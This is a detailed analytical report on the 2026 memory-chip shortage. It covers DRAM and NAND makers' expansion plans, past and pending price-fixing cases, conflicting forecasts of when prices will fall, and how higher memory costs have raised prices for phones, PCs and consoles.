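The long-term agreements could make it harder for CXMT and YMTC to sell their extra output. Hwang describes the agreements as a competitive weapon as well as protection for earnings. A cloud company that has already promised to buy from Samsung and Micron until 2030 has less reason to test a new supplier's chips. The extra output would then go mostly to buyers without such agreements, and prices would fall first for those buyers.

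### Are makers building at the peak again?

Much of the evidence fits the old boom-and-bust pattern. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron slowed their projects when prices were low, sped them up when prices soared, and will add much of the new supply at about the same time. Micron's expected spending for 2027 rose by about $15 billion between March and September 2026, while DRAM prices also rose steeply.

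Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, instead attributes the spending to the clear view of demand that signed long-term orders provide and to the long lead times of new fabs, according to TMTPost's *美光科技：2027财年上半年资本支出约为250亿美元，下半年将更高* ("Micron's capital spending"). The orders make this boom different from earlier ones, but they cover only part of the risk. Customers have guaranteed Micron about $35 billion of revenue a year, less than it plans to invest in 2027. Most of the agreements end in 2030, while Micron's American building plan runs to 2035. A fab that opens in 2028 would have about two years under those contracts, after which Micron would have to find buyers for its output.

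Makers also face physical limits. On its June earnings call, Micron said construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers were among the factors limiting supply, according to moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Micron has the money to build more. It generated $33.2 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to 3 September and plans to increase share buybacks from 9 December, aiming to eventually return all its excess cash to shareholders.

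Tools are another bottleneck. Advanced DRAM lines use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A maker that has a cleanroom may still have to wait for its machines. Packaging limits, by contrast, restrict HBM far more than conventional DRAM. If a maker can't stack enough HBM, it can use the wafers for DDR5 instead, which makes a glut of conventional DRAM more likely.

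Most of these limits delay new supply without preventing it, and a delay can make a glut worse if it causes several fabs to open in the same year. But Micron is putting most of its extra 2027 spending into buildings rather than tools. Tools usually cost more than the building, and a cleanroom produces nothing without them. If demand weakens in 2027, Micron can leave part of the space unused, and if demand holds up, it can add capacity much faster than it could by starting a new fab.

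Makers therefore seem to be following the old pattern, although they have better information about demand than before and can still stop expanding partway. Whether they stop depends on how willing each is to leave an expensive building empty while its competitors fill theirs.

### Have the makers held back supply on purpose?

Memory makers have held back supply before, as Micron did openly in 2023. This was legal as long as Micron decided alone. Companies break American antitrust law when they agree with competitors to limit output or fix prices.

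Makers were still restricting shipments in October 2026, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters. Total output is unlikely to fall that much, since Counterpoint found DRAM shipments still growing in the third quarter. The sources probably meant the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements. Much of that reduction can be explained by makers sending memory to customers with contracts, which does not require them to produce less.

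A large maker may also have good reason to limit its output even without an agreement with rivals. If a company with a third of the market raises its output by 30% and its rivals don't change theirs, total supply rises by 10%. The effect on the company's revenue depends on how much more buyers purchase when the price falls.

| Expansion | Change in revenue if buyers purchase 0.2% more for each 1% fall in price | Change if they purchase 0.5% more |
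|---|---|---|
| Maker with a third of the market adds 30% | −19% | +7% |
| Maker with a tenth of the market doubles output | +24% | +65% |

In the middle column, the large maker sells more memory but brings in less revenue, because the price falls by 38% on everything it sells. The small maker gains because it has little existing revenue to lose. A small expansion raises a maker's revenue only if its market share is below the responsiveness of demand, here 0.2 or 0.5. With a responsiveness of 0.2, CXMT would gain revenue by expanding alone, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would each lose revenue, so those three would have a reason to hold back without any conspiracy. With 0.5, all four would gain revenue, and a failure to expand would need another explanation. Buyers respond more strongly over several years than over one quarter, so restraint is easier to explain in the short run.

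### The cartel of 1999–2002

Between 1999 and 2002, DRAM makers ran a cartel that fixed the prices they charged Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway. Competitors met to discuss prices, based their quotes on what they had agreed, and exchanged sales information to check that everyone was complying, according to InternetNews' *Samsung Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing*.

Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004 and paid $160 million, and Hynix paid $185 million in 2005, according to the US Department of Justice. Four Infineon executives served four to six months in prison. Samsung agreed to pay $300 million, then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in US history, according to MLex's *U.S. Department of Justice* (2005). Micron avoided a fine by cooperating under the department's leniency programme, though prosecutors charged one of its sales managers with obstruction of justice.

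Later accusations were harder to prove. Buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for allegedly agreeing to limit supply between 2016 and 2018, but a court dismissed the case and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. James (2026) reports in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* that, by mid-2026, federal courts had twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts.

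### The 2026 lawsuit

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses filed *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*, a new suit against the same three companies, in California. They say the companies cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, abandoned DDR4 and then failed to expand conventional DRAM as prices soared. They argue that in a competitive market at least one maker would have raised output to win sales from the others, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026).

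The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the case they had already won, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise disagreed and let the suit go ahead. At this stage she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so her decision is not a finding that the companies fixed prices, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* notes.

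American law allows companies in a concentrated market to watch each other and make similar decisions, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement need "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) describes how Judge Wise treated each one.

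| Claim | Judge's view at this stage |
|---|---|
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not enough alone, since HBM was more profitable when the move began |
| They made contracts for HBM but failed to expand conventional DRAM despite record prices | Suggests an agreement |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new fabs | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided to leave DDR4 within one quarter | Suggests an agreement |
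| All three began asking customers almost the same questions in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| Executives met at trade conferences | Given no weight |
| They told investors about their plans to limit supply | Does not set the case apart from the one that failed |

Some of this conduct has an ordinary explanation. Makers were losing money in 2023, and stopping a new fab saved cash they badly needed. They also had reason to expect more competition from CXMT in DDR4. Judge Wise set that argument aside because it was not in the complaint, but the companies can raise it later. The claim that they refused to expand looks weaker now that Micron has nearly doubled its investment in a year, although much of that increase came after prices had already multiplied.

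The customer questions are harder to explain. The companies pointed to the AI boom, but Judge Wise noted that the boom had begun years before January 2026. The rise in prices better explains the timing. DRAM prices had risen by more than half in the previous quarter, so makers had good reason to find out which orders were real. This explains why each company would question its customers, but not why all three would use nearly the same wording. The similar wording could have come from a shared industry template, a customer passing one maker's form to another, or an agreement among the companies.

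If the companies exchanged drafts or discussed production limits, their internal documents may show it. The Korean news site Newspim pointed out in September that the plaintiffs could get access to those documents if the motion to dismiss failed. The companies' formal answers are due on 7 December 2026.

In a separate criminal investigation, South Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas on 15 July over alleged price-fixing of the small chips that connect processors to memory, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*. Those companies sell parts for memory modules, and the raids are not evidence that Samsung, SK hynix or Micron conspired to limit DRAM supply.

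## How long will the shortage last, and what could end it?

At the end of November 2026, most independent forecasters expected DRAM to stay scarce through 2027 and get cheaper in 2028. They expected NAND flash prices to start falling in the first half of 2027. Memory makers predict a longer shortage, but they benefit if customers believe them.

### The makers' forecasts and everyone else's

SK hynix predicts a longer shortage than Samsung or Micron. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that the shortage would peak in 2027 and continue through 2030 (TechSpot, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*, 2026). In late August he gave the same date and said he saw no sign of a glut (金融界, *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026, "SK hynix CEO: memory shortage will last until 2030"). The company repeated the forecast in October, when it reported record quarterly revenue of 104.6 trillion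 won (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026), or $78.3 billion (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Samsung said in October that the shortage would last until 2028.

Some companies that build memory chips into modules predict a worse shortage. The chairman of Adata, in Taiwan, expects it to last about another decade. Chang Chia-kun, who runs its rival Apacer, said in July that only 30% of 2026's planned volume of conventional DRAM would be available in 2027, according to 财联社's *又一家大厂警告！宇瞻科技CEO称明年全球DRAM供应量将下降70%* (2026) ("Apacer's CEO says global DRAM supply will fall 70% next year"). TrendForce expects total DRAM output to grow, so Chang's figure makes more sense as an estimate of the supply left for module companies, which compete with data centres for chips.

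Investment banks expect memory prices to start falling in 2028. Jefferies said so as early as June, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體價格大漲延續至2027年 2028年才有望迎緩解契機* (2026) ("Memory price surge to continue into 2027, with relief only in 2028"). Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, followed by an easier 2028, according to 张's *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (2026) ("A strong 2027, a cautious 2028"). The Chinese broker GF Securities expects a much steeper fall than Goldman does. In its base case, conventional DRAM prices could be 50% lower in 2028 than in 2027, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026) ("GF Securities sees conventional DRAM falling 50% in 2028").

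| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Jefferies | Prices rise through 2027, relief in 2028 | Advises clients who trade memory shares |
| July to October | SK hynix | Shortage through 2030 | Sells memory |
| September | Counterpoint Research | Gradual price decline unlikely for at least 18 months | Sells market research |
| October | Samsung | Shortage until 2028 | Sells memory, and also uses it in its own phones |
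| 18 November | Counterpoint Research | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | As above |
| 22 November | Goldman Sachs | Conventional DRAM 19% cheaper in 2028 | Recommends buying Samsung and SK hynix shares |
| 27 November | TrendForce | DRAM contract prices fall from early 2028 | Sells market research and price data |
| Late November | GF Securities | Conventional DRAM 50% cheaper in 2028 | Favours Micron, SK hynix and Samsung shares |

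Deloitte, which advises companies across the industry, puts the end of the shortage in 2029 or 2030.

SK hynix was still negotiating contracts until 2030 when it made its October forecast, and customers have more reason to sign them if they expect scarcity to last that long. But 张 reports that the company will also invest about 54 trillion won (roughly $40 billion) in two more fabs, so its managers probably believe much of what they tell customers. The new fabs also make the shortage less likely to last as long as the managers predict.

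The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because prices can fall during a shortage. *"반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* ("Banks cut Samsung and SK hynix targets") (김, 2026) reports that Goldman expects DRAM supply to fall 5.1% short of demand in 2027 and 1.2% short in 2028. Goldman expects prices to fall in 2028 despite the remaining shortage, because buyers will not have to compete as hard. SK hynix could therefore be right that customers will want more memory than it can ship until 2030, even if they pay less for it each year from 2028.

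Recent forecasts for much shorter periods have been badly wrong. In June, Jefferies expected memory prices to rise 40–50% in the third quarter and another 30–40% in the fourth, a total of at least 82%. DRAM prices rose about 20% in the third quarter. If TrendForce's forecast of 10–15% for the fourth is right, they will have risen less than 40% over the six months.

### How TrendForce changed its view

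On 30 July TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027. Its *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecast that the gap between DRAM supply and demand would widen in 2027, because server shipments would grow faster than the 17% of 2026 while new fabs would add little output before 2028. For NAND, however, TrendForce expected more supply and downward pressure on prices as early as the second half of 2027.

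By 18 November it expected the increases to shrink. At an event in Seoul, it forecast that DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Those ranges compound to a rise of 8–31% over the year.

A week later it lowered its revenue forecasts, and two days after that it published two scenarios for DRAM prices. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) ("Will the memory price surge end after late 2027?") describes both announcements.

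| Date | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Prices keep rising through 2027 | Supply loosens in the second half of 2027 |
| 25 November | Shortage lasts through 2027, but prices may be flat in the second half | Contract prices flat or down as much as 5% in early 2027, then falling |
| 27 November, base case | Contract prices of all products fall from the first quarter of 2028 | Oversupply in 2027 |
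| 27 November, pessimistic case | Contract prices of conventional DRAM fall from the fourth quarter of 2027, and faster in 2028 | No separate case |

TrendForce's lowered revenue forecasts for 2027 are still very high. It now expects $1.153 trillion for DRAM, up 69%, and $419.3 billion for NAND, up 29%, according to IT之家. TrendForce had raised its forecasts sharply before this cut, so the new total of about $1.57 trillion is still 23% more than it forecast in May. The total is also 46% more than the $1,075.5 billion that Gartner (2026) forecast in August.

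Revenue can also grow strongly in a year when prices hardly move. DRAM prices rose by roughly 95%, 60% and 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, and a rise of about 12% looks likely for the fourth. That would put the fourth-quarter price almost 30% above the 2026 average. If prices then stayed flat throughout 2027, the 2027 average would exceed the 2026 average by the same amount. Goldman's forecast that conventional DRAM will cost 32% more in 2027 therefore implies very little further increase during that year.

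Annual averages can make a decline look gentler too. Suppose the price is steady throughout 2027 and then falls by the same percentage every quarter. For the 2028 average to be 19% lower than 2027's, as Goldman expects, the price would have to fall about 8% a quarter. By the end of 2028 it would be down 29%.

### Why some buyers cut their orders

The first cuts came early in the fourth quarter of 2026, when some Chinese cloud providers reduced their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM outside their long-term agreements. They did so because they could not get enough GPUs for the servers that would have used the memory. North American cloud providers quickly bought the DRAM instead.

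GF Securities estimates that the cuts affected about 1% of world DRAM demand. That is small next to the 5.1% shortfall Goldman expects in 2027, but close to the 1.2% shortfall it expects in 2028. If another group of buyers withdrew on the same scale that year and nobody replaced them, supply would almost meet demand.

In NAND, Chinese providers began cutting their 2027 orders for solid-state drives around the middle of the quarter. Besides the lack of GPUs, their reasons included high inventories and slow progress in earning money from AI, according to 권. North American companies ordered more drives, but not enough to make up the difference. Meanwhile, YMTC became more flexible on price. TrendForce now expects NAND contract prices to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and predicts that prices for every type of NAND will be falling from the second quarter of 2027. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元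 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) ("TrendForce forecasts slower DRAM price growth") calls this a full downward cycle.

TrendForce's second announcement concerned a wider loss of confidence. Since early in the fourth quarter, companies throughout the supply chain had been reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028, and DRAM buying had slowed slightly. TrendForce gave three reasons:

- The results of the U.S. midterm elections could affect how fast companies build data centres.
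- Nvidia might change how it helps neoclouds finance their purchases.
- U.S. export rules could reduce the number of AI servers in Asia.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export rules. One new rule restricts advanced AI chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Foundries also need permission to export certain advanced chips they make for Chinese designers. Neither rule covers ordinary server memory, but fewer AI processors in Asia would mean fewer servers that need it.

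TrendForce published two cases because it could not yet tell how much these developments would reduce demand, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) ("Low visibility of demand raises the risk of falling DRAM contract prices in 2028"). In the base case, the growth of server shipments slows in 2028, just as makers add a lot of new supply. In the pessimistic case, it slows in 2027, neoclouds cut investment or merge, BIS tightens its rules again, and companies use up their inventories instead of buying. The dates of the first fall in conventional DRAM prices are only one quarter apart in the two cases, so the start date matters less than how quickly buyers cut back.

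### Falling spot prices and shares

Spot prices had also begun to fall. On 27 November the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell 0.7% to $60.33, and an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell almost 1% to $42.71, according to DRAMeXchange figures that 권 reports. Four days earlier, the price of a common 512-gigabit flash product had dropped 3.2% to $13.79. すまほん!! reports that buyers of consumer DRAM preferred to use up their stock.

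These declines are small, and DDR5's spot price was still about 26% above September's contract price of $48 for a chip of the same size. Contract prices can therefore rise in the fourth quarter while spot prices fall toward them. If spot prices drop below contract prices, large buyers will have a much better argument for a discount.

Memory shares began falling long before spot prices did. They slid in June and July 2026, and in early August Goldman told clients that investors were worrying too much, according to 金融界's *高盛：市场对存储器行业担忧过度，重申三星电子及SK海力士“买入”评级* (2026) ("Goldman: worries about the memory industry are excessive"). By late November, Goldman was more cautious itself and expected conventional DRAM prices to fall 19% in 2028, rather than the 5% it had forecast earlier. It also cut its target share prices by 30% for Samsung and 43% for SK hynix, but still recommended both.

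On 23 November Samsung shares closed at 177,500 won, their lowest since the end of March, and SK hynix shares at 1,085,000 won, their lowest since mid-April, according to 김. Goldman calculated that investors were already allowing for no growth in cloud providers' capital spending in 2028 and for memory prices 40% below Goldman's baseline. The share prices show that many investors no longer believed the chipmakers' account of a shortage lasting until 2030, but they aren't proof that such a slump is coming, because investors read the same forecasts as everyone else.

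### How a cut in AI spending would reach memory makers

Suppose a cloud provider expects to need 100 units of memory next year. It has committed to buy 60 under long-term agreements and plans to buy the other 40 as needed. It also has 10 spare units in stock. If it cuts its spending plans, it can drop the 40 uncommitted units first, because that costs it nothing.

| Units needed | Uncommitted purchases, keeping its stock | Uncommitted purchases, using its stock |
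|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 90 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0, with 10 units to spare |

If the provider needs 20% less memory, its uncommitted purchases fall by half, from 40 units to 20. If it also uses up its spare stock, they fall by three-quarters, to 10. Makers would see orders collapse even though the provider was still installing 80% of the memory it had planned. Part of this fall would be temporary, because the provider can use that stock only once.

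The agreements become harder to maintain when the provider needs fewer than 60 units, because it may then resell the surplus or ask the maker for better terms. Reselling would lower the spot price, widening its gap with the contract price and giving other customers a reason to renegotiate too.

Chinese cloud providers have already taken the first two steps in NAND by cutting orders while they had plenty of stock. In DRAM, the process stopped at the first step because other buyers wanted the chips. Those buyers could take them because the GPU shortage affected mainly Chinese companies. If lenders or investors lost confidence in AI as a whole, North American providers would cut their orders at the same time.

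Phone and PC makers could absorb some of the surplus. Many have put less memory in their products because of the cost, and they would buy more if prices fell. Since they would do so only after the drop had begun, they could limit it but not prevent it.

### Borrowed money

The more cloud providers borrow, the more easily a change in investors' mood can reduce their spending. A provider that earns 70 and invests 100 raises the other 30 from lenders or shareholders. If they refuse, it has to use its savings or cut investment by 30%, even if its customers are buying as much computing as before.

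Some providers had already reached that position by July, when TrendForce noted that they were spending more cash than their businesses generated. Expensive memory is part of the reason. TrendForce expected memory to account for almost half of large providers' capital spending in 2026, so the high prices caused by the boom could help end it.

In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was increasing the risks to the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. If these are roughly the nine companies whose 2026 capital spending TrendForce puts at $957 billion, their bond sales would equal nearly a third of that spending.

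Nvidia's support for neoclouds is circular financing, because the neoclouds use the money to buy Nvidia's processors. If Nvidia cut this support, they would buy fewer processors, and demand for HBM and server memory would fall. Lenders might then doubt whether the remaining neoclouds could repay their debts.

Data-centre delays are another danger for indebted companies, which have to pay for processors and memory on arrival but earn nothing until the building has power and customers. On 21 November Elon Musk warned that delays could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital, according to 권. Goldman also lists delays among the main risks to its forecast, along with software that lets AI companies use memory more efficiently.

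### Why demand could hold up

A pullback by neoclouds could remove much of the shortage, even though Samsung has responded to worries about them by saying they make up only about 8% of the market. If they account for that share of memory demand and cut their purchases in half, total demand would fall by 4%. That would eliminate most of the shortfall Goldman expects in 2027 and turn the one it expects in 2028 into a surplus.

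Samsung's argument therefore depends on larger companies taking the memory that neoclouds give up. Larger companies did this when the Chinese providers cut their DRAM orders, and may well do it again. Micron's managers expect supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to 张.

Makers also had little stock to sell. Goldman estimated that Samsung and SK hynix held two to four weeks' worth of DRAM and NAND at the end of June, compared with a normal four to five. Adding another week and a half's worth would take about 3% of a year's output, so refilling their warehouses could hide a modest fall in demand for several months.

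HBM should continue to take wafers from ordinary memory. Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027, then to $237 billion in 2028. Much of the growth in 2027 comes from higher prices. Growth slows to 19% in 2028, when makers will have many more wafers to divide between HBM and other memory.

The forecasters disagree most about how quickly demand for conventional DRAM will grow. 财联社 cites an unnamed report that forecasts annual growth of 15% in supply and 22% in demand for memory other than HBM in 2027 and 2028. Over the two years, supply would grow 32% and demand 49%, making the shortage much worse than in 2026. Goldman expects supply and demand to be nearly balanced in 2028 because it assumes weaker demand from phone and PC makers and more Chinese output, with CXMT's output growing 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028.

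### How far would prices have to fall?

The 2028 forecasts are easier to compare with production costs if the average price in 2027 is set at 100.

| Conventional DRAM in 2028 | Price, with 2027 = 100 |
|---|---|
| Goldman, base case | 81 |
| GF Securities, optimistic case | 75 |
| GF Securities, base case | 50 |
| Price that investors were allowing for, by Goldman's calculation | 49 |
| Range in which customers could gain by breaking contracts, by Goldman's calculation | 37–55 |
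| GF Securities, pessimistic case | 25 |
| Production cost, rough estimate | 12 |

GF Securities expects conventional DRAM to sell for $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and for $12, $8 or $4 in 2028, depending on the scenario. The lowest price is close to the DRAM average in the third quarter of 2025, before the steepest increases. Even at $4, makers would be charging about twice the estimated production cost of about $2 per gigabyte. That estimate multiplies the average DRAM price in spring 2026 by Micron's ratio of production costs to sales at the time. It is crude, because Micron's figures include NAND and HBM, and because the cost of each chip rises when a fab is partly idle.

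Goldman reached a similar result for Samsung. It estimated that if memory prices fell in 2028 as steeply as in recent severe downturns, Samsung's operating profit would be 54% below the base case, but its operating margin would still be 35%. In 2023, by contrast, SK hynix and Micron made heavy losses.

Customers could default on their long-term agreements well before memory makers start losing money. Goldman thinks they would have a real financial reason to do so in the next two years only if conventional DRAM prices fell 32–54% below its base case. GF Securities' base case for 2028 is already within that range, if Goldman's thresholds apply to that year. If so, the two firms disagree about whether an ordinary downturn would give customers reason to default or only an extreme one would. Goldman adds that defaults would do makers limited further damage.

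If prices fall in 2028, the shortage-era price rises will be over, but a bust may or may not follow. Kwak expects demand to decline slowly or level off in the next downturn, but none of the price forecasts covers the years after 2028, when the makers' new fabs will be producing more. According to 财联社, some people in the industry expect AI data-centre spending to level off in 2029. Most of Micron's agreements run out in 2030.

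## What has the shortage done to consumers, and will cheap memory return?

By early December 2026, memory for a home PC cost about six times as much as before the shortage. Phones, laptops and consoles also cost more, and many of the cheapest models had disappeared. Retail prices will probably fall again, possibly steeply, but they would return to 2025 levels only if memory makers sold close to cost.

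### Prices in the shops

Burke and colleagues averaged prices from a sample of shop listings in September 2025 and again a year later. Besides the 363% rise for 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits (usually pairs of matching modules), they found a 294% rise for DDR4 kits of the same size. Prices of 2-terabyte solid-state drives (SSDs) rose 137% for models with the fast NVMe connection and 183% for those with the older SATA one.

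An independent check in Germany produced similar figures. The hardware site ComputerBase has recorded prices every month since mid-September 2025. Günsch reports in *Speicherpreise im Check* ("Memory prices checked") that after one year, memory was up 370% and SSDs roughly 130%. By 15 November 2026, Günsch put the increases at 446% for memory and 162% for SSDs. Hard drives, which store data on magnetic discs instead of flash, were up 151%, so buyers could not avoid steep price increases by switching to them.

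Dollar figures vary more, mostly because some are averages and others are the cheapest offers. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* takes its averages from the price-comparison site PCPartPicker. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives an average for late November, and *RAM-Preise* ("RAM prices") (Jakobi, 2026) gives the cheapest offers in early December.

| 32 GB DDR5 kit | Before the shortage | 2026 |
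|---|---|---|
| US average, DDR5-6000 (Tom's Hardware) | $108 in August 2025 | $572 in August |
| US average (Pritchard) | | about $675 in late November |
| Cheapest US offer, DDR5-6000 (Jakobi) | $72 | $430–440 in early December |
| One Kingston kit in Germany (Günsch) | €114 in September 2025 | €640 in mid-November |

Prices have risen roughly sixfold, whether measured by averages or by bargains. Comparing the latest average with the old $72 bargain would exaggerate the rise to ninefold.

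Retail prices may not have caught up with chip prices. A 32-gigabyte kit contains sixteen 16-gigabit chips. At September's contract price of $48 each, those chips would cost $768, more than the average finished kit did in November. Module makers and shops were probably still selling stock they had bought for less. If so, retail prices could keep rising for a while after contract prices level off.

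### Why cheap phones suffer most

Memory is only part of the cost of making a device, so device prices have risen less than memory prices. At the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus, memory cost four times as much in October 2026 as a year earlier, while laptop and PC prices rose much less, according to Reich's (2026) *RAM kostet viermal so viel wie vor einem Jahr* ("RAM costs four times as much as a year ago").

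Suppose a basic phone costs $90 to make, including $15 for memory, and a high-end phone costs $600, including $60 for memory. If memory prices quadruple, the basic phone costs $45 more to make, a 50% increase. The high-end phone costs $180 more, a 30% increase, and its buyers can more easily afford it. In 2025, companies shipped 173 million phones priced below $100. According to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), shipments of such phones in the second quarter of 2026 were almost 60% lower than a year earlier.

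IDC's August forecast put the average price of a phone at $581 for 2026, up 27.6%. IDC has since become slightly less pessimistic about shipments in 2026 but much more pessimistic about 2027. The table combines the August forecast with the February forecasts by IDC (2026) and Popal and Jeronimo (2026), and with the December forecast described by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* and by La Rocco in *Speicherkrise* ("Memory crisis").

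| IDC forecast from | Phone shipments, 2026 | Average price, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | −12.6% |

The August figure for 2027 is calculated from Gangwar's report that IDC cut its forecast for that year by 72 million phones. IDC now expects 953 million, the first total below a billion since 2012, at an average price of $682.

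These averages overstate how much more a given phone costs. As La Rocco points out, the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no other phone changes in price. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. If those phones sell for $130 on average and every price stays the same, their decline alone would raise the overall average from $455 to about $584. This rise is more than half of the increase IDC forecasts over the same period. The calculation overstates the effect somewhat, because some phones leave the category when their makers raise the price above $200. IDC's expectation that every major brand will raise prices by 10–30% is a better guide to what an individual buyer will face.

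People in poorer countries lose the most because they buy more cheap phones. IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in the United States. It also expects Android shipments to fall 15.8% and iPhone shipments to fall 2.8%.

### Computers, consoles and smaller specifications

PC prices were 20% higher over the first three quarters of 2026, while unit sales were 7% lower, according to IDC figures in La Rocco. IDC expects prices to be 34.8% higher in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, and to rise another 15.7% in 2027. Shipments would then fall to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. Some shops were still selling laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500 during the holiday sales, which IDC thinks may be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop so cheaply.

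Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks, iPads, HomePods and Vision Pro headset, among other products. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, compared the rise in memory prices to a "100-year flood". Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 twice within a year, and Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2.

On 1 August, Microsoft raised the price of Xbox consoles by $100 for models with 512 gigabytes of storage and $150 for those with 1 terabyte. It also decided to discontinue the 2-terabyte model. Microsoft said that memory and storage for consoles already cost more than 2.5 times as much as before, and that it expected the cost to double again by autumn 2027. TrendForce's later forecasts imply that DRAM prices will rise much less, by 19–43% between the third quarters of 2026 and 2027, and that flash prices will fall. If TrendForce is right, Microsoft will have less reason to raise console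 prices sharply again.

The Raspberry Pi 5, a small circuit-board computer popular with hobbyists, is an extreme case because memory makes up so much of its cost. The 16-gigabyte version went up by $80 in November to $385, more than three times its price at the end of 2025, according to Günsch.

Some companies have kept prices down by including less memory. Early in 2026, IDC expected that a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 of storage might be replaced by one with 8 and 128 at the same price, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. Average selling prices would not reflect this effective price increase. Microsoft has been changing Windows 11 to run better with 8 gigabytes, because adding more would now make the cheapest PCs too expensive.

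### Micron's exit from Crucial

Micron used to sell memory modules and SSDs directly to consumers under the brand Crucial. It announced in December 2025 that it would leave that business, according to *Blame AI for Your Empty Wallet*. In a statement quoted by OSnews, Micron's Sumit Sadana said the purpose was "to improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers".

The decision to close Crucial is the clearest case of a memory maker choosing data centres over consumers, and it came early in the steepest rise in prices. Its effect on retail prices is harder to measure, because closing a brand does not in itself reduce chip production, and companies such as Corsair and Kingston still sell modules with chips from several makers. But those companies must compete for the chips that large customers leave, whereas Crucial belonged to a company that made its own.

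### Does expensive hardware push people into the cloud?

Amazon predicts that more customers than ever will consider its cloud because of hardware costs. Burke and colleagues go further. They say that small businesses can no longer afford to upgrade their own servers and have to rent, and they suggest that this outcome may be the goal.

Higher memory prices do make renting a computer more attractive. Suppose a small design firm needs a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory, and the other parts cost $2,700. With memory at its lowest recorded price, $329, the workstation would have cost $3,029. At the lowest price available in August 2026, $3,399, it would have cost $6,099. Suppose also that a similar machine in the cloud costs $1.50 an hour.

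| | Cost of buying | Hours of use before buying is cheaper | Years, at 1,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old memory price, rent $1.50 | $3,029 | about 2,000 | 2 |
| August 2026 price, rent $1.50 | $6,099 | about 4,100 | 4 |
| August 2026 price, rent $2.00 | $6,099 | about 3,000 | 3 |

Cloud providers also buy memory, so rents can rise too, as in the last row. But a provider can spread the cost over more users. The firm's own workstation would sit idle for more than 7,700 hours a year, when a provider could rent the same memory to someone else. Large providers may also have price ceilings in their supply agreements. Scarcity therefore makes renting shared memory more attractive relative to owning it.

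It is unclear how many people have switched for this reason. Growth in cloud revenue is a poor measure because so much of it comes from AI customers. Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional* treats greater dependence on cloud storage as an open question. Renting also does little for someone who needs a cheap phone, because the phone needs its own memory to connect to the cloud.

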